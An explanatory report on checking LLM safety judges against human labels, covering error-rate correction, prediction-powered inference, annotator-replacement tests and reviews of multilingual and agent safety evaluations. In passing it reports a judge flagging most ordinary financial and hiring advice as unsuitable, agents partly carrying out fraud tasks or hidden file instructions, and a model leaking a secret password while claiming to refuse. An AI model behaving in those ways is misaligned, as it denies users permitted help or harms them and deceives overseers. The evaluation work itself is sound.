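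## How a judge or panel is validated against human labels

If every member of a panel makes the same mistake, their votes can't reveal it, so a developer needs human labels to find it. Validation means collecting those labels, measuring the judge's errors against them, and using the measured errors to correct the judge's results.

Suppose a judge flags 8% of 10,000 chatbot responses as harmful. If its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.95, the responses divide as follows.

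| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 318 | 35 | 353 |
| Harmless | 482 | 9,165 | 9,647 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

The true rate of harm is 3.5%, and more than half of the flags are false alarms. The developer sees only the bottom row and has to estimate the rest from a human-labelled sample.

### Designing the check

The raters need a definition of "harmful" that settles doubtful cases, such as a dangerous recipe with a step missing. The judge also needs to be checked separately on each property it rates, because it can be good at one and poor at another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compared language models with human annotators on ten datasets. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested rated colour well enough to replace a human annotator, but they struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

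The sample should be drawn at random from the outputs on which the developer will use the judge. Because harm is concentrated among the flagged responses, a developer might instead have people label 100 flagged and 100 passed responses. They would find about 40 harmful responses among the flagged ones and probably one or none among the passed ones. Unweighted counts would give the judge a sensitivity of about 0.99 and a specificity of 0.62. Weighting flagged and passed responses 8 to 92, their ratio in the full set of outputs, corrects for the uneven sampling. But the estimated sensitivity is then 1.00 if the passed sample contains no harmful response and 0.78 if it contains one.

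Several people should label each item independently, without seeing the judge's verdict. When harm is rare, even careful raters' mistakes can make a good judge appear to miss many harmful responses. If 3.5% of responses are harmful and a rater wrongly marks 2% of the harmless ones, 5.4% of responses are labeled harmful. A perfect judge would flag only 64% of those, so its measured sensitivity would be 64%. With three raters whose errors are independent, the majority label is wrong on only 0.1% of harmless responses, and the perfect judge's measured sensitivity rises to 97%.

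Before measuring errors, the developer fixes the model version, the prompt, the sampling settings and the rule that turns the model's reply into a label. Changing any of these creates a different judge, whose errors may differ. When the developer picks the best of many prompts, part of its score is luck, as with the best of many metrics, so the developer also needs separate labelled items for choosing the prompt. If 20 prompts all have a true sensitivity of 0.90 and make independent errors on 100 harmful responses, the highest measured sensitivity will be about 0.96.

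### Why a panel needs its own error rates

A panel's error rates depend on more than the error rates of its members. The table shows three judges, each with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, under three rules for combining their votes.

| Panel flags a response if | Sensitivity, independent errors | Specificity, independent errors | Sensitivity, identical errors | Specificity, identical errors |
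|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least one judge flags it | 0.992 | 0.857 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| at least two flag it | 0.896 | 0.993 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| all three flag it | 0.512 | 0.9999 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

A real panel's rates usually fall between these extremes, and the developer has to measure them directly to find out where. The developer therefore treats the whole panel as one judge, fixing both the prompts and the rule for combining votes, including how to handle ties and a model that fails to answer. Replacing one member, or switching from a majority to a unanimity rule after seeing the labels, requires a new measurement on unseen items.

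Calderon and colleagues tested panels in this way, treating the majority label across several models and prompts as one judge's output. The panels did no better than single models given four labelled examples in the prompt.

### Correcting the reported rate

The judged rate is a mixture of harmful responses that the judge catches and harmless ones that it wrongly flags:

judged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

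Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a judged rate of 8%, this is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85 = 3.5%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to LLM judges, estimating sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set.

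The result depends heavily on specificity when harm is rare. If specificity is really 0.93, the true rate is 0.01 / 0.83 = 1.2%, about a third of the first answer. At 0.92, false alarms alone would account for all the flags, and the estimate is zero. Below 0.92, the estimate is negative, and the developer has to report it as zero. Sensitivity matters much less here, since lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the estimate only from 3.5% to 4.0%.

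The same method works for judges that choose among more than two labels, using a table of error rates for every pair of true and judged labels. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers with six possible review scores and a judge that favoured the middle of the scale. The true number of "weak accept" papers was 250. The uncorrected judge gave 312 papers that score on average, and the correction reduced this to 265. But the standard error rose from 2.4 to 11.8, because it then also reflected the uncertainty in all the estimated error rates.

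### Where the uncertainty comes from

If a developer treats the judge's verdicts as correct, an estimated rate of 8% from 10,000 responses has a 95% interval of 7.5% to 8.5%, well above the true rate of 3.5%. In simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, Lee and colleagues found that such intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates where false positives and false negatives cancelled out.

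A sound interval includes uncertainty from both sets of data. If θ is the corrected rate, p the judged rate on n test responses, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of harmless and harmful responses in the calibration set, the approximate variance of θ is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)².

The first term is sampling error in the test set, and the other two are uncertainty about specificity and sensitivity. A random calibration sample of 500 responses would contain about 482 harmless and 18 harmful ones. The interval for the true rate is then 3.5% ± 2.4 points. The specificity term supplies 87% of the variance, so judging 100,000 responses instead of 10,000 would narrow the interval only to ± 2.3 points. (Lee and colleagues adjust the formula slightly to make it more accurate for small samples.)

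The mix of harmful and harmless responses in the calibration set also affects precision. With the same 500 labels, 250 harmful and 250 harmless responses would give ±3.1 points, because the rate depends mostly on specificity. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten responses of each kind to estimate the judge's error rates, then dividing the remaining labels accordingly. However, the best division for estimating the rate leaves few harmful responses for measuring sensitivity, which a developer may also want to know.

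Lee and colleagues also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and treating human votes as the truth. They used 10% of the votes for calibration and repeated the split 100 times. For the six chatbots, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average, too wide to separate chatbots of similar quality.

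The 500 human labels can also be used alone to estimate the harm rate. In the example, this human-only estimate has an interval of ± 1.6 points, narrower than the corrected judge's ± 2.4. Lee and colleagues calculate when a judge improves on the human-only estimate, assuming it can label unlimited responses. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above 0.85 when the true rate is 50% and, by their formula, above about 0.97 when it is 3.5%. None of the seven judges they assessed on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

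### Prediction-powered inference

The corrected rate does worse than human labels alone partly because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates, not to estimate the rate of harm directly. Prediction-powered inference uses them for both purposes. It takes the judge's average on the unlabelled responses and adds the human average minus the judge's average on the labelled ones. Suppose humans flag 18 of the 500 labelled responses (3.6%) and the judge flags 41 of them (8.2%). The correction is −4.6 points, so if the judge flags 8.0% of the unlabelled responses, the estimate is 3.4%.

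The correction has sampling error too, so this version can be less precise than ignoring the judge. The remedy is to give the judge a weight λ:

estimate = human rate on labelled items + λ × (judged rate on unlabelled items − judged rate on labelled items).

With λ = 0 this is the human rate alone, and with λ = 1 it is the version above. The best weight here is about 0.37, which gives 3.6% + 0.37 × (8.0% − 8.2%) = 3.5%. The judge is used only to detect that the labelled sample contained slightly more suspicious-looking responses than the rest, and the formula lowers the human rate to correct for this. The table compares the methods, using 500 random human labels and 10,000 other responses.

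| Method | 95% interval around the rate |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 1.6 points |
| Judge, corrected by sensitivity and specificity | ± 2.4 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | ± 2.0 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.37 | ± 1.3 points |

The last method is as precise as about 730 human labels would be without a judge.

In 2026, Gao and colleagues extended the method to comparisons between two translation systems. For each sentence, they subtract one system's human score from the other's, then do the same with the metric scores. When unlabelled text is plentiful, the fraction of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between these two differences. A correlation of 0.6 saves about 36% of the labels, and a correlation of 0.25 saves about 6%. They rank metrics by the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio, which is the average of this squared correlation over all pairs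 of systems.

Squaring removes the sign, so a metric that consistently ranks outputs backwards can have a high ratio. This is reasonable for prediction-powered inference, which can give the metric a negative weight, but it makes the ratio useless for choosing a metric to use on its own. The savings from typical metrics are modest. On six WMT datasets, the absolute correlation between human and metric differences averaged only 0.17 to 0.25 over all metrics and pairs of systems.

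Combining a metric with human labels is more reliable than using the metric alone. When Gao and colleagues used GEMBA, a GPT-4 judge, without human labels, its nominal 95% intervals for the difference between two systems contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Adding human labels brought this close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human labels alone. They recommend having people rate both systems on the same sentences, because using different sentences for each system increased the variance by 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

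A standard significance test can also be unreliable when the sample is very small. In simulations with 20 labelled sentences and two equally good systems, the test wrongly showed a difference in 7% to 12% of trials instead of the intended 5%, while a permutation test stayed at about 5%. The standard test treats the best weight and the variance as known, although both are estimated from the same few labels.

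### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, for yes/no scores and randomly sampled labels, no unbiased method has lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best weight. The correlation between the judge's scores and the true labels therefore limits how many human labels any such method can save. The paper also proves that the squared correlation is at most one half whenever the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the evaluated model gets a good score. In that case, a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many outputs it scores.

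In the example, 96.5% of the model's responses are harmless, and the judge labels 94.8% of all responses correctly, so the condition holds. The squared correlation is 0.33, which means that using the judge saves at most a third of the human labels. A judge that caught every harmful response but also flagged an equal number of harmless ones would still save slightly less than half. The limit applies unless the judge makes mistakes less often than the model produces harmful responses. This becomes harder to achieve as the model gets safer, even if the judge is the more capable of the two.

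Dorner and colleagues tested how far a judge reduces the number of labels needed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, in which experts compare chatbot answers. With yes/no verdicts, adding a judge helped less than doubling the labels would have, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge report probabilities instead helped somewhat, but still less than doubling the labels when the model being judged was as good as the judge.

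The models in those tests are now old, but this doesn't affect the proof. The proof's condition fails if judging a task is much easier than doing it. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could in principle save up to three quarters of the labels. Dividing the outputs into groups and sampling each separately might also exceed the limit, though it rarely did in the team's tests of strong models.

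### Reusing labels on new outputs

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same source. This assumption can fail when a developer reuses an old calibration set, because the rate of harm may have changed. Suppose 30% of the responses in the old set were harmful because its designers had tried to provoke the model. The same judge would have flagged 30.5% of all responses in that set, so the average difference between the human and judge labels would be −0.5 percentage points. Applied to the new responses, this correction lowers the estimated rate of harm from 8% to 7.5%, which is still more than double the true rate.

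The formula based on sensitivity and specificity still gives 3.5%, because neither depends on how common harm is. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations that kept the judge's error rates fixed and varied the true rate in the calibration set from half to one and a half times the rate in the test set. Their estimate stayed unbiased, but the prediction-powered estimate became biased. This robustness is the main reason to accept the formula's wider intervals.

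The formula requires the judge's error rates to stay the same, but they can change with the mix of responses even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose its specificity is 0.98 on short responses and 0.88 on long ones. If 70% of the harmless responses in the calibration set are short, its overall specificity is 0.95. If only half of those in the new set are short, it is 0.93. The developer, still using 0.95, would report a harm rate of 3.5% when the true rate is 1.2%.

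Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's result and then combining them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also proposes a version that allows the judge's error rates to differ between groups of outputs. Both approaches need enough labels in every group, and they help only if the developer groups outputs by a feature that affects the judge's error rates.

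### Whether a judge may replace an annotator

Researchers often want to know whether they can use an LLM for labelling in place of hiring another person. Agreement scores don't settle this, because there is no accepted score above which the answer is yes. Calderon and colleagues propose a test with a definite result, the alternative annotator test:

1. At least three people label the same random sample of 50 to 100 items.
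2. Set one person aside. For each item, compute the share of the remaining people who agree with the LLM and the share who agree with the person set aside.
3. Count how often the LLM does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the LLM. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the LLM's share of items is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance ε, which reflects the lower cost of using an LLM.
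5. Repeat for each person, correct for running several tests, and accept the LLM if it passes against at least half of them.

For example, suppose three people label a response "safe", "safe" and "harmful", and the LLM labels it "safe". If we set aside the third person's label, the LLM does better than that person, because its label matches both remaining labels and the third person's matches neither. If we instead set aside the first person's label, the LLM and the first person tie, because each matches one of the two remaining labels.

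Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On eight of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with plain prompts. None passed on the other two, MT-Bench and SummEval's news summaries, though two passed on SummEval when the prompt included four labelled examples. Those models are dated, so the results matter less now than the method.

The allowance makes the test more lenient than its name suggests. The team used 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost more. Suppose the LLM does better than an expert on 20 of 200 items, worse on 40 and equally well on 140. The LLM does at least as well as the expert on 80% of items, and the expert does at least as well as the LLM on 90%, but with the 0.2 allowance the LLM still passes (p = 0.005). That may be acceptable for labelling restaurant reviews. In safety work, where an LLM's mistakes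 may do serious harm, a developer might want a smaller allowance.

Rare labels are a more serious problem. If 3 of 100 responses are harmful and the annotators are always right, an LLM that calls everything safe ties with each annotator on 97 items and loses on 3. Its share is 0.97 against their 1.00, so it passes easily with either allowance, although it misses every harmful response. The team offers a modified version for unbalanced labels. Even so, the test checks whether an LLM can replace an annotator, and a developer who wants to report a harm rate still needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

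### When raters legitimately disagree

All these methods need a correct label for each item. Lee and colleagues assume that raters agree or that some rule settles their disagreements, which they list as a limitation. But careful raters disagree about some responses because the definition can be read two ways or because they weigh the risks differently. If 60% of all suitable raters would call a response safe, a majority of three chosen at random will call it harmful 35% of the time. Adding raters makes the majority label more repeatable but doesn't show that the minority is wrong.

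How the developer treats borderline responses can decide which judge looks better. Suppose that of 1,000 responses, 900 are clearly safe, 20 are clearly harmful and 80 are borderline, with most raters leaning towards safe. Judge X flags all the harmful and borderline responses. Judge Y flags 12 of the harmful ones and nothing else.

| How errors are counted | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with the majority label | 80 errors | 8 errors |
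| A verdict that no reasonable rater would accept | 0 errors | 8 errors |

Scored against the majority label, Y is ten times better than X, although it misses 40% of the clear harm. For the second count, the rating form has to ask raters to mark every label they would accept. This count also has a weakness, because it gives both judges full credit on the borderline responses even though X reports a harm rate of 10% and Y reports 1.2%. A developer therefore also has to decide how to treat borderline cases and write that rule into the definition, so that the raters and the judge both follow it.

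Researchers can also estimate the share of raters who would call each response harmful and compare the judge's probabilities with that share. This preserves information that a majority label discards. By contrast, Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under the alternative annotator test's usual score for labels always gives the majority label. If raters split 60 to 40 in favor of "safe" on every response in a set, that judge would call every response safe, even though 40% of the human labels were "harmful". Their paper includes a variant that gives minority opinions more weight. High disagreement among raters also makes any LLM less likely to pass the standard test, which can be a useful warning that the instructions are unclear or the raters unsuitable.

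### Whether agreement establishes validity

Agreement with human raters shows that a judge reproduces their labels, but the labels may not measure the property the developer cares about. If raters call a response harmful whenever it mentions a weapon, a judge that does the same will have perfect sensitivity and specificity but still miss politely worded harm. The corrections above cannot detect this problem because they all treat the human label as the truth. Wei and Jia, for example, define a translation system's true quality as the average of infinitely many human judgements, so any fault shared by all raters is counted as part of the true quality. Such faults can be large, as when professional translators overturned WMT's earlier rankings.

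Even when the human labels are right, high agreement with them doesn't guarantee accurate model scores. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 95% agreement can overstate or understate a model's score by as much as 5 points. If it overstates one model and understates another, it can reverse a true difference of almost 10 points, and leading models often differ by only a few points. Their example of a complete reversal uses a judge's own answers as the answer key. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes/no questions right, model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B the same 80 plus 15 more. The true scores are 85 for A and 95 for B. Grading against the judge's answers counts the extra correct answers as wrong and the errors shared with the judge as right, so A scores 95 and B scores 85.

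For some properties, there is arguably no truth beyond human judgement. If a judge is meant to predict which answer users prefer, their choices are the standard, and the remaining problem is to ask the right users. This doesn't apply to claims of fact, such as whether a set of instructions would produce a toxin.

Another reply, suggested by Calderon and colleagues' approach, is that the practical alternative to an LLM judge is usually a human annotator with similar faults. If the LLM represents a group of annotators at least as well as one of its members does, replacing that member with the LLM doesn't make the evaluation less valid. This justifies the substitution, but it doesn't show that the evaluation was valid to begin with.

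The most useful addition to human labels is evidence that doesn't come from the same kind of rater. For factual properties, a developer can have specialists test a sample, such as by running code that a chatbot claims will break into a computer. For other properties, the developer can try the judge on deliberately altered answers, as AutoMetrics did. Rewriting a harmful answer in polite language shouldn't change the verdict, but removing the one step that makes the answer dangerous should reverse it. A judge that agrees with raters on 95% of ordinary responses but fails these tests has probably learned what harmful answers usually look like rather than what makes them harmful.

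## What human checks of LLM judges in safety evaluations have found

Studies that compare LLM judges with human raters on safety labels have reached very different results. Some report kappas above 0.8, while one found that judges did little better than chance. The studies used different judges, but much of the gap comes from differences in the outputs that people labelled and the rules they followed.

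*Omni-SafetyBench* and *IndicSafeEval* report two of the most favourable results. In *Omni-SafetyBench*, the majority verdict of five judges had a kappa of 0.82 with the majority human label on 500 items. *IndicSafeEval* reports kappas of 0.81 to 0.84 for two-way labels in three languages. Agreement was weaker in *IndicSafe*, with a kappa of about 0.64, and weakest in *MHSafeEval*, with kappas of 0.33 to 0.39, although the judges in *MHSafeEval* gave the same label as the humans 78% to 87% of the time. Together, these kappas and percentages imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on roughly 64% to 81% of items, so one label must have been far more common than the rest.

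Even a kappa of 0.82 isn't enough for a developer to work out what share of harmful items a judge misses. If the judge makes as many misses as false alarms, this kappa means that it misses 9% of harmful items when half of all items are harmful, and 16% when a tenth are. Comparing the majority vote of several judges with the majority vote of several people tends to raise agreement, because voting removes some of the random error on both sides.

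### One judge in ten languages

AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada jointly ran a larger check, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). They gave two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. An unnamed third model judged whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and people then labelled the same responses. The work dates from around February 2025, so the error rates may not apply to current judges.

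| Language of the prompts | Judge and humans differed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less each |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The most common cause was a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named person's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The response explained what condition the hair had to be in and recommended consulting a professional. The judge accepted it because it was factual and contained a warning. The human rater rejected it because the tone and detail seemed to encourage the test. In a Telugu case, a model listed the steps for an advertising campaign with a faked video of a brand's spokesperson and added a short section on ethics at the end. The judge accepted the response,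 citing that section.

Other mistakes came from reading too literally. A model that had to keep the password "Delta012" secret answered in French that it couldn't reveal the password, but could remind the user that it wasn't "Delta012". The judge accepted the stated refusal and recorded that the model had protected the secret. In Farsi, the judge often overlooked refusals that came in the middle of a response instead of at the start. The Farsi rater found that models often explained themselves before declining, possibly because a blunt refusal can seem impolite.

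The Japanese team published full counts for 400 prompts per model, so missed harm can be separated from false alarms. The percentages and kappas below are calculated from those counts.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that humans called unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, flagged by the judge | 41 (51%) | 11 (37%) |
| Acceptable responses flagged by the judge | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement on acceptability | 90% | 95% |
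| κ | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The judge missed a larger share of Model 2's unacceptable responses, but raw agreement is higher for Model 2 because it produced fewer of them. A developer who relied on the judge would have reported that 10% of Model 1's responses and 3% of Model 2's were unacceptable, while human raters found 20% and 8%. The judge still ranked the two models in the right order.

The Japanese team concluded from the lack of false alarms that the judge shows promise as a screening tool, but that depends on what the screening is for. If the developer sends only flagged responses to human reviewers, the reviewers spend no time on false alarms, but they never see 59 of the 111 unacceptable responses. A safety screen usually needs to miss few unacceptable responses, even if that means a tolerable number of false alarms.

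The perfect record on false alarms is also doubtful, because the human raters could see the judge's verdict and which model had written the response. A rater who sees that the judge has flagged a response may look harder for a fault in it or defer to the judge, and either would hide false alarms. Seeing the verdict would also make raters more likely to accept responses that the judge had passed, so the true number of misses may be even higher.

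### How far the language figures can be compared

The ranking of languages is much less reliable than the finding about warnings. Vij and colleagues define the discrepancy as the share of cases in which the judge's evaluation differs from the human one, but they don't say whether disagreements about refusals count. In French, the judge and humans agreed on acceptability in 97% of cases, which is consistent with a discrepancy of 8.3% only if the figure also includes refusals or some other difference. In the Japanese counts, the two disagreed on acceptability for 7% of responses and on refusal for 20%. A high discrepancy may therefore mean that a judge misses harm, or only that it fails to recognise polite refusals.

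The mix of prompts also differed between languages. The Cantonese and Farsi tests left out attempts to override a model's instructions. These attempts caused the most disagreement in every language where the institutes tested them, except English, so including them might have raised the figures for Cantonese and Farsi.

The replies that the judge read were also not always in the language of the prompt. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and another answered half of the Cantonese prompts in English. In the Japanese test, 62% of the outputs for one set of prompts were in English. The Telugu figure therefore comes from a test in which the judge was reading English much of the time, often in replies to questions that the model had misunderstood.

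Human raters were another source of variation. Farsi and Telugu each had a single rater, so nobody could measure how repeatable those labels were. South Korea used four reviewers, who often disagreed with one another and sometimes changed their own labels on a second reading. Reviewers occasionally reconsidered a label because they had seen the judge's output, which may have improved the label but made it less useful as an independent check.

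Raters also disagreed about warnings, the main issue on which they were meant to correct the judge. The Cantonese rater accepted a response explaining how to make fake news videos of a public figure, because it contained a warning and the guidelines seemed to allow this. The rater thought the rule questionable but followed it. Raters in other languages rejected similar responses. A judge that accepts any response with a warning would agree with the Cantonese rater and disagree with the others, even if it read every language equally well.

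These problems weaken comparisons between languages. But the trouble with warnings appears in the French, Japanese, Telugu and English results, which came from different teams of raters, so one person or one translation is unlikely to explain it.

### Judging what an agent did

The same network of institutes then tested agents, which are language models that can use tools such as an email program or a file reader. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests, but the agent had to handle a file with hidden malicious instructions or might reveal private data by mistake. Two models acted as agents with simulated tools, and two others judged the complete record of each agent's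 reasoning, actions and final answer.

The larger judge's ratings differed from the human ratings in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language. For the smaller judge, whose developer claims support only for English, the range was 23% to 41%. Both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili on most kinds of task. With at most 312 records per language, a discrepancy rate of 25% has a 95% interval of about ±5 points, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

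The judges were usually more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin. The judges sometimes misread the task, for example by treating an instruction to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one as harmless. In other cases, an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had already done part of the harm, while some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. One judge noted that an agent had started a task but still classified the outcome as an outright refusal.

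Part of this was avoidable, because the judges had to decide whether each task was malicious or harmless before assessing the agent's behaviour, even though the testers already knew. The French team pointed this out and tried a prompt that asked only about the outcome. Giving a judge the known facts of a test removes one source of error without requiring a better model.

Seah and colleagues conclude that LLM judges disagree with people more about agents than about conversations. They acknowledge that the models, languages and risks also changed, but think the drop in agreement is probably general. The agents also failed more often than the conversational models, which could account for much of the drop. In the conversational test, people found 85% of one model's responses acceptable and 74% of the other's, while the agents passed only 46% and 23% of their tasks on average.

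A judge that misses half of all failures and never raises a false alarm, much like the one in the Japanese test, will disagree with people on 10% of responses if 20% of the responses are failures. If 65% are failures, roughly the rate for the two agents, it will disagree on 33%, even though it still misses the same share of failures. Only separate figures for missed failures and false alarms could establish whether agents are harder to judge.

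This exercise protected the raters from influence better than the first one did, because the testers kept the judges' verdicts off the main rating sheet. Raters could still consult the verdicts, so the human labels weren't fully independent. The discrepancy figures also leave out cases that people marked as impossible to assess, such as some technical failures. The judges had no such option, so in real use they would have given those cases a verdict too.

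The exercise compared each of its two judges with the human raters separately and didn't combine their votes, so it gives no direct estimate of how a panel would perform. Both judges tended to be lenient in most languages, so counting a failure only when both flagged an agent would have made the leniency worse.

### Violence and regulated advice

How well judges agree also depends on the type of harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, whose translation test appeared earlier, also compared six judges on two sets of GPT-4o-Mini responses. Responses in the first set gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or helped with automated decisions such as hiring. Those in the second concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. The table shows how often two judges agreed on the English responses, and Krippendorff's alpha for all six.

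| Question about the response | Advice and decisions: agreement | α | Violence and crime: agreement | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Is it a refusal? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Does it include warnings? | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

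On helpfulness, the judges agreed about 90% of the time in both sets, but alpha was 0.19 in the advice set and 0.78 in the violence set. Given the formula for alpha, these figures imply that more than nine in ten labels in the advice set were the same, compared with about two thirds in the violence set.

When rating safety, the judges agreed far less about advice than about violence. Much of the disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which flagged most of the advice and explained that a language model shouldn't give it. The actual pattern is close to one in which five judges pass every response and the sixth flags 79% of them. In that case, any two judges would agree 74% of the time on average, and alpha would be slightly negative.

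A majority vote would almost always overrule Claude Haiku 4.5 on these responses. Without human labels, the study can't show whether the vote would correct an overcautious judge or discard the verdict of the only judge that detected a problem. Which of these is true depends on the developer's policy about financial and similar advice.

The results for violence look better, but the task was probably easier. GPT-4o-Mini answered most of those queries with refusals or standard disclaimers, so the judges mainly had to recognise a refusal. Their alpha of 0.90 on that question is weak evidence of how well they would assess a subtle or partly harmful answer. There were also only 56 English query-response pairs about violence, compared with 300 about advice, and the 300 were variations on 50 original queries.

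The contrast held in all six languages. Alpha for safety stayed between −0.04 and −0.01 on advice, while on violence it ranged from 0.61 in French to 0.42 in Telugu. (The French and Farsi results for advice are identical on every question, probably because of a copying error, so one of those languages may lack a valid result.)

The researchers read some of the verdicts in English and Hindi and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at noticing what a response contained than what it lacked. It called one Hindi response unsafe because it had no warnings, but called the English original safe even though that had none either. The judge in the government tests had a different fault, giving too much credit to warnings that were present. Both faults make a judge unreliable when a response's safety depends on whether its warnings are adequate.

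### Labelling only what a judge has flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reported the least favourable result. It tested four specialised safety judges, including LlamaGuard-3 and the HarmBench classifier, on responses to harmful requests, some of which people or programs had altered to get past a model's safeguards. The study used 100 requests and four models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful.

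The paper describes 1,437 of the 6,642 responses as harmful, or 78%, and 5,205 as harmless, or 22%. The percentages are swapped, since 1,437 is 21.6% of 6,642. The counts are right, because the paper also reports that the number of responses falls with each step from rating 1 to rating 5. The two harmless ratings, 1 and 2, must therefore cover at least two fifths of the total, which rules out a harmless share of 22%.

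For the main comparison, the researchers used a subset of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless for every combination of model and type of request. A judge that always gave the same verdict would score 50%. The judges averaged 57% according to the text, but 53% according to a figure caption. Changing the score at which a judge flags a response didn't help. For responses from Llama 3.1 8B, the judge JailJudge gave a randomly chosen harmful response a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the type of request.

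These figures don't measure how accurate the judges are in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. The researchers did this because most responses were plain refusals, and labelling them would have used up the budget without producing many interesting cases.

First, the study has no data on harmful responses that StrongREJECT passed. If all the judges miss the same kind of harm, the study can't reveal it. Its results concern false alarms and telling them apart from true alarms.

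Second, the harmless responses are unusual because a safety judge had already wrongly flagged each of them as harmful. A judge that makes the same mistakes as StrongREJECT will score 50% on the balanced subset, even if it is right about 95% of all responses. The low scores are therefore strong evidence that these judges share false alarms, but weak evidence that any of them performs near chance in general.

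The researchers attribute the low accuracy mainly to changes in the requests, models and subject matter, but their own results suggest that selection matters at least as much. If altered requests were the main cause of the errors, responses to unaltered requests should have been the easiest to judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, they were among the hardest, and the HarmBench classifier got only 45% of them right.

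The finding still matters for a common kind of test in which developers sample many responses to each harmful request and count the model as failing on that request if a judge flags any of them. Suppose every response is harmless and the judge wrongly flags 1% of them. The reported failure rate is 1% with one response per request, but 63% with 100 responses per request if the errors are independent. People found only about a fifth of the responses flagged by StrongREJECT harmful, so a single flag was poor evidence that a model had produced a harmful response.

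*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the share of flags that are correct. This is sensible when each request has one flagged response, but it makes the rate too low when there are several. If one flag in five is correct and the flags are independent, a request with five flagged responses has a 67% chance of at least one harmful response, not the 20% that the correction gives. This is why the paper's other suggestion, to collect several flagged responses before drawing a conclusion, works. It helps less if the responses are similar, because the judge may make the same mistake about all of them.

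Agreement between the four judges didn't reliably show that they were right, either. On some requests they were almost unanimous but still disagreed with the human labels. When three judges were wrong about a response, the fourth was much less accurate than usual. Both results fit the earlier evidence of correlated errors.

The researchers also found that keeping only the 41 requests with the most accurate verdicts raised average accuracy to 70%. They used the same human labels to choose these requests and to measure accuracy, so some of the gain may be due to chance. If a test included only requests that judges handle well, a model could also become less safe on the others without any change in its score.

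The human labels also have limits. An outside service supplied 4,272 of them, from raters who had passed a ten-question quiz. The researchers checked 90 of these labels and agreed with 95%. They told raters to assess whether a model had tried to comply, not whether its instructions would work, so a response with useless instructions for a weapon could count as harmful. Estimating real danger would require different labels, and the same judges might do better or worse against them.

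### The effect of style

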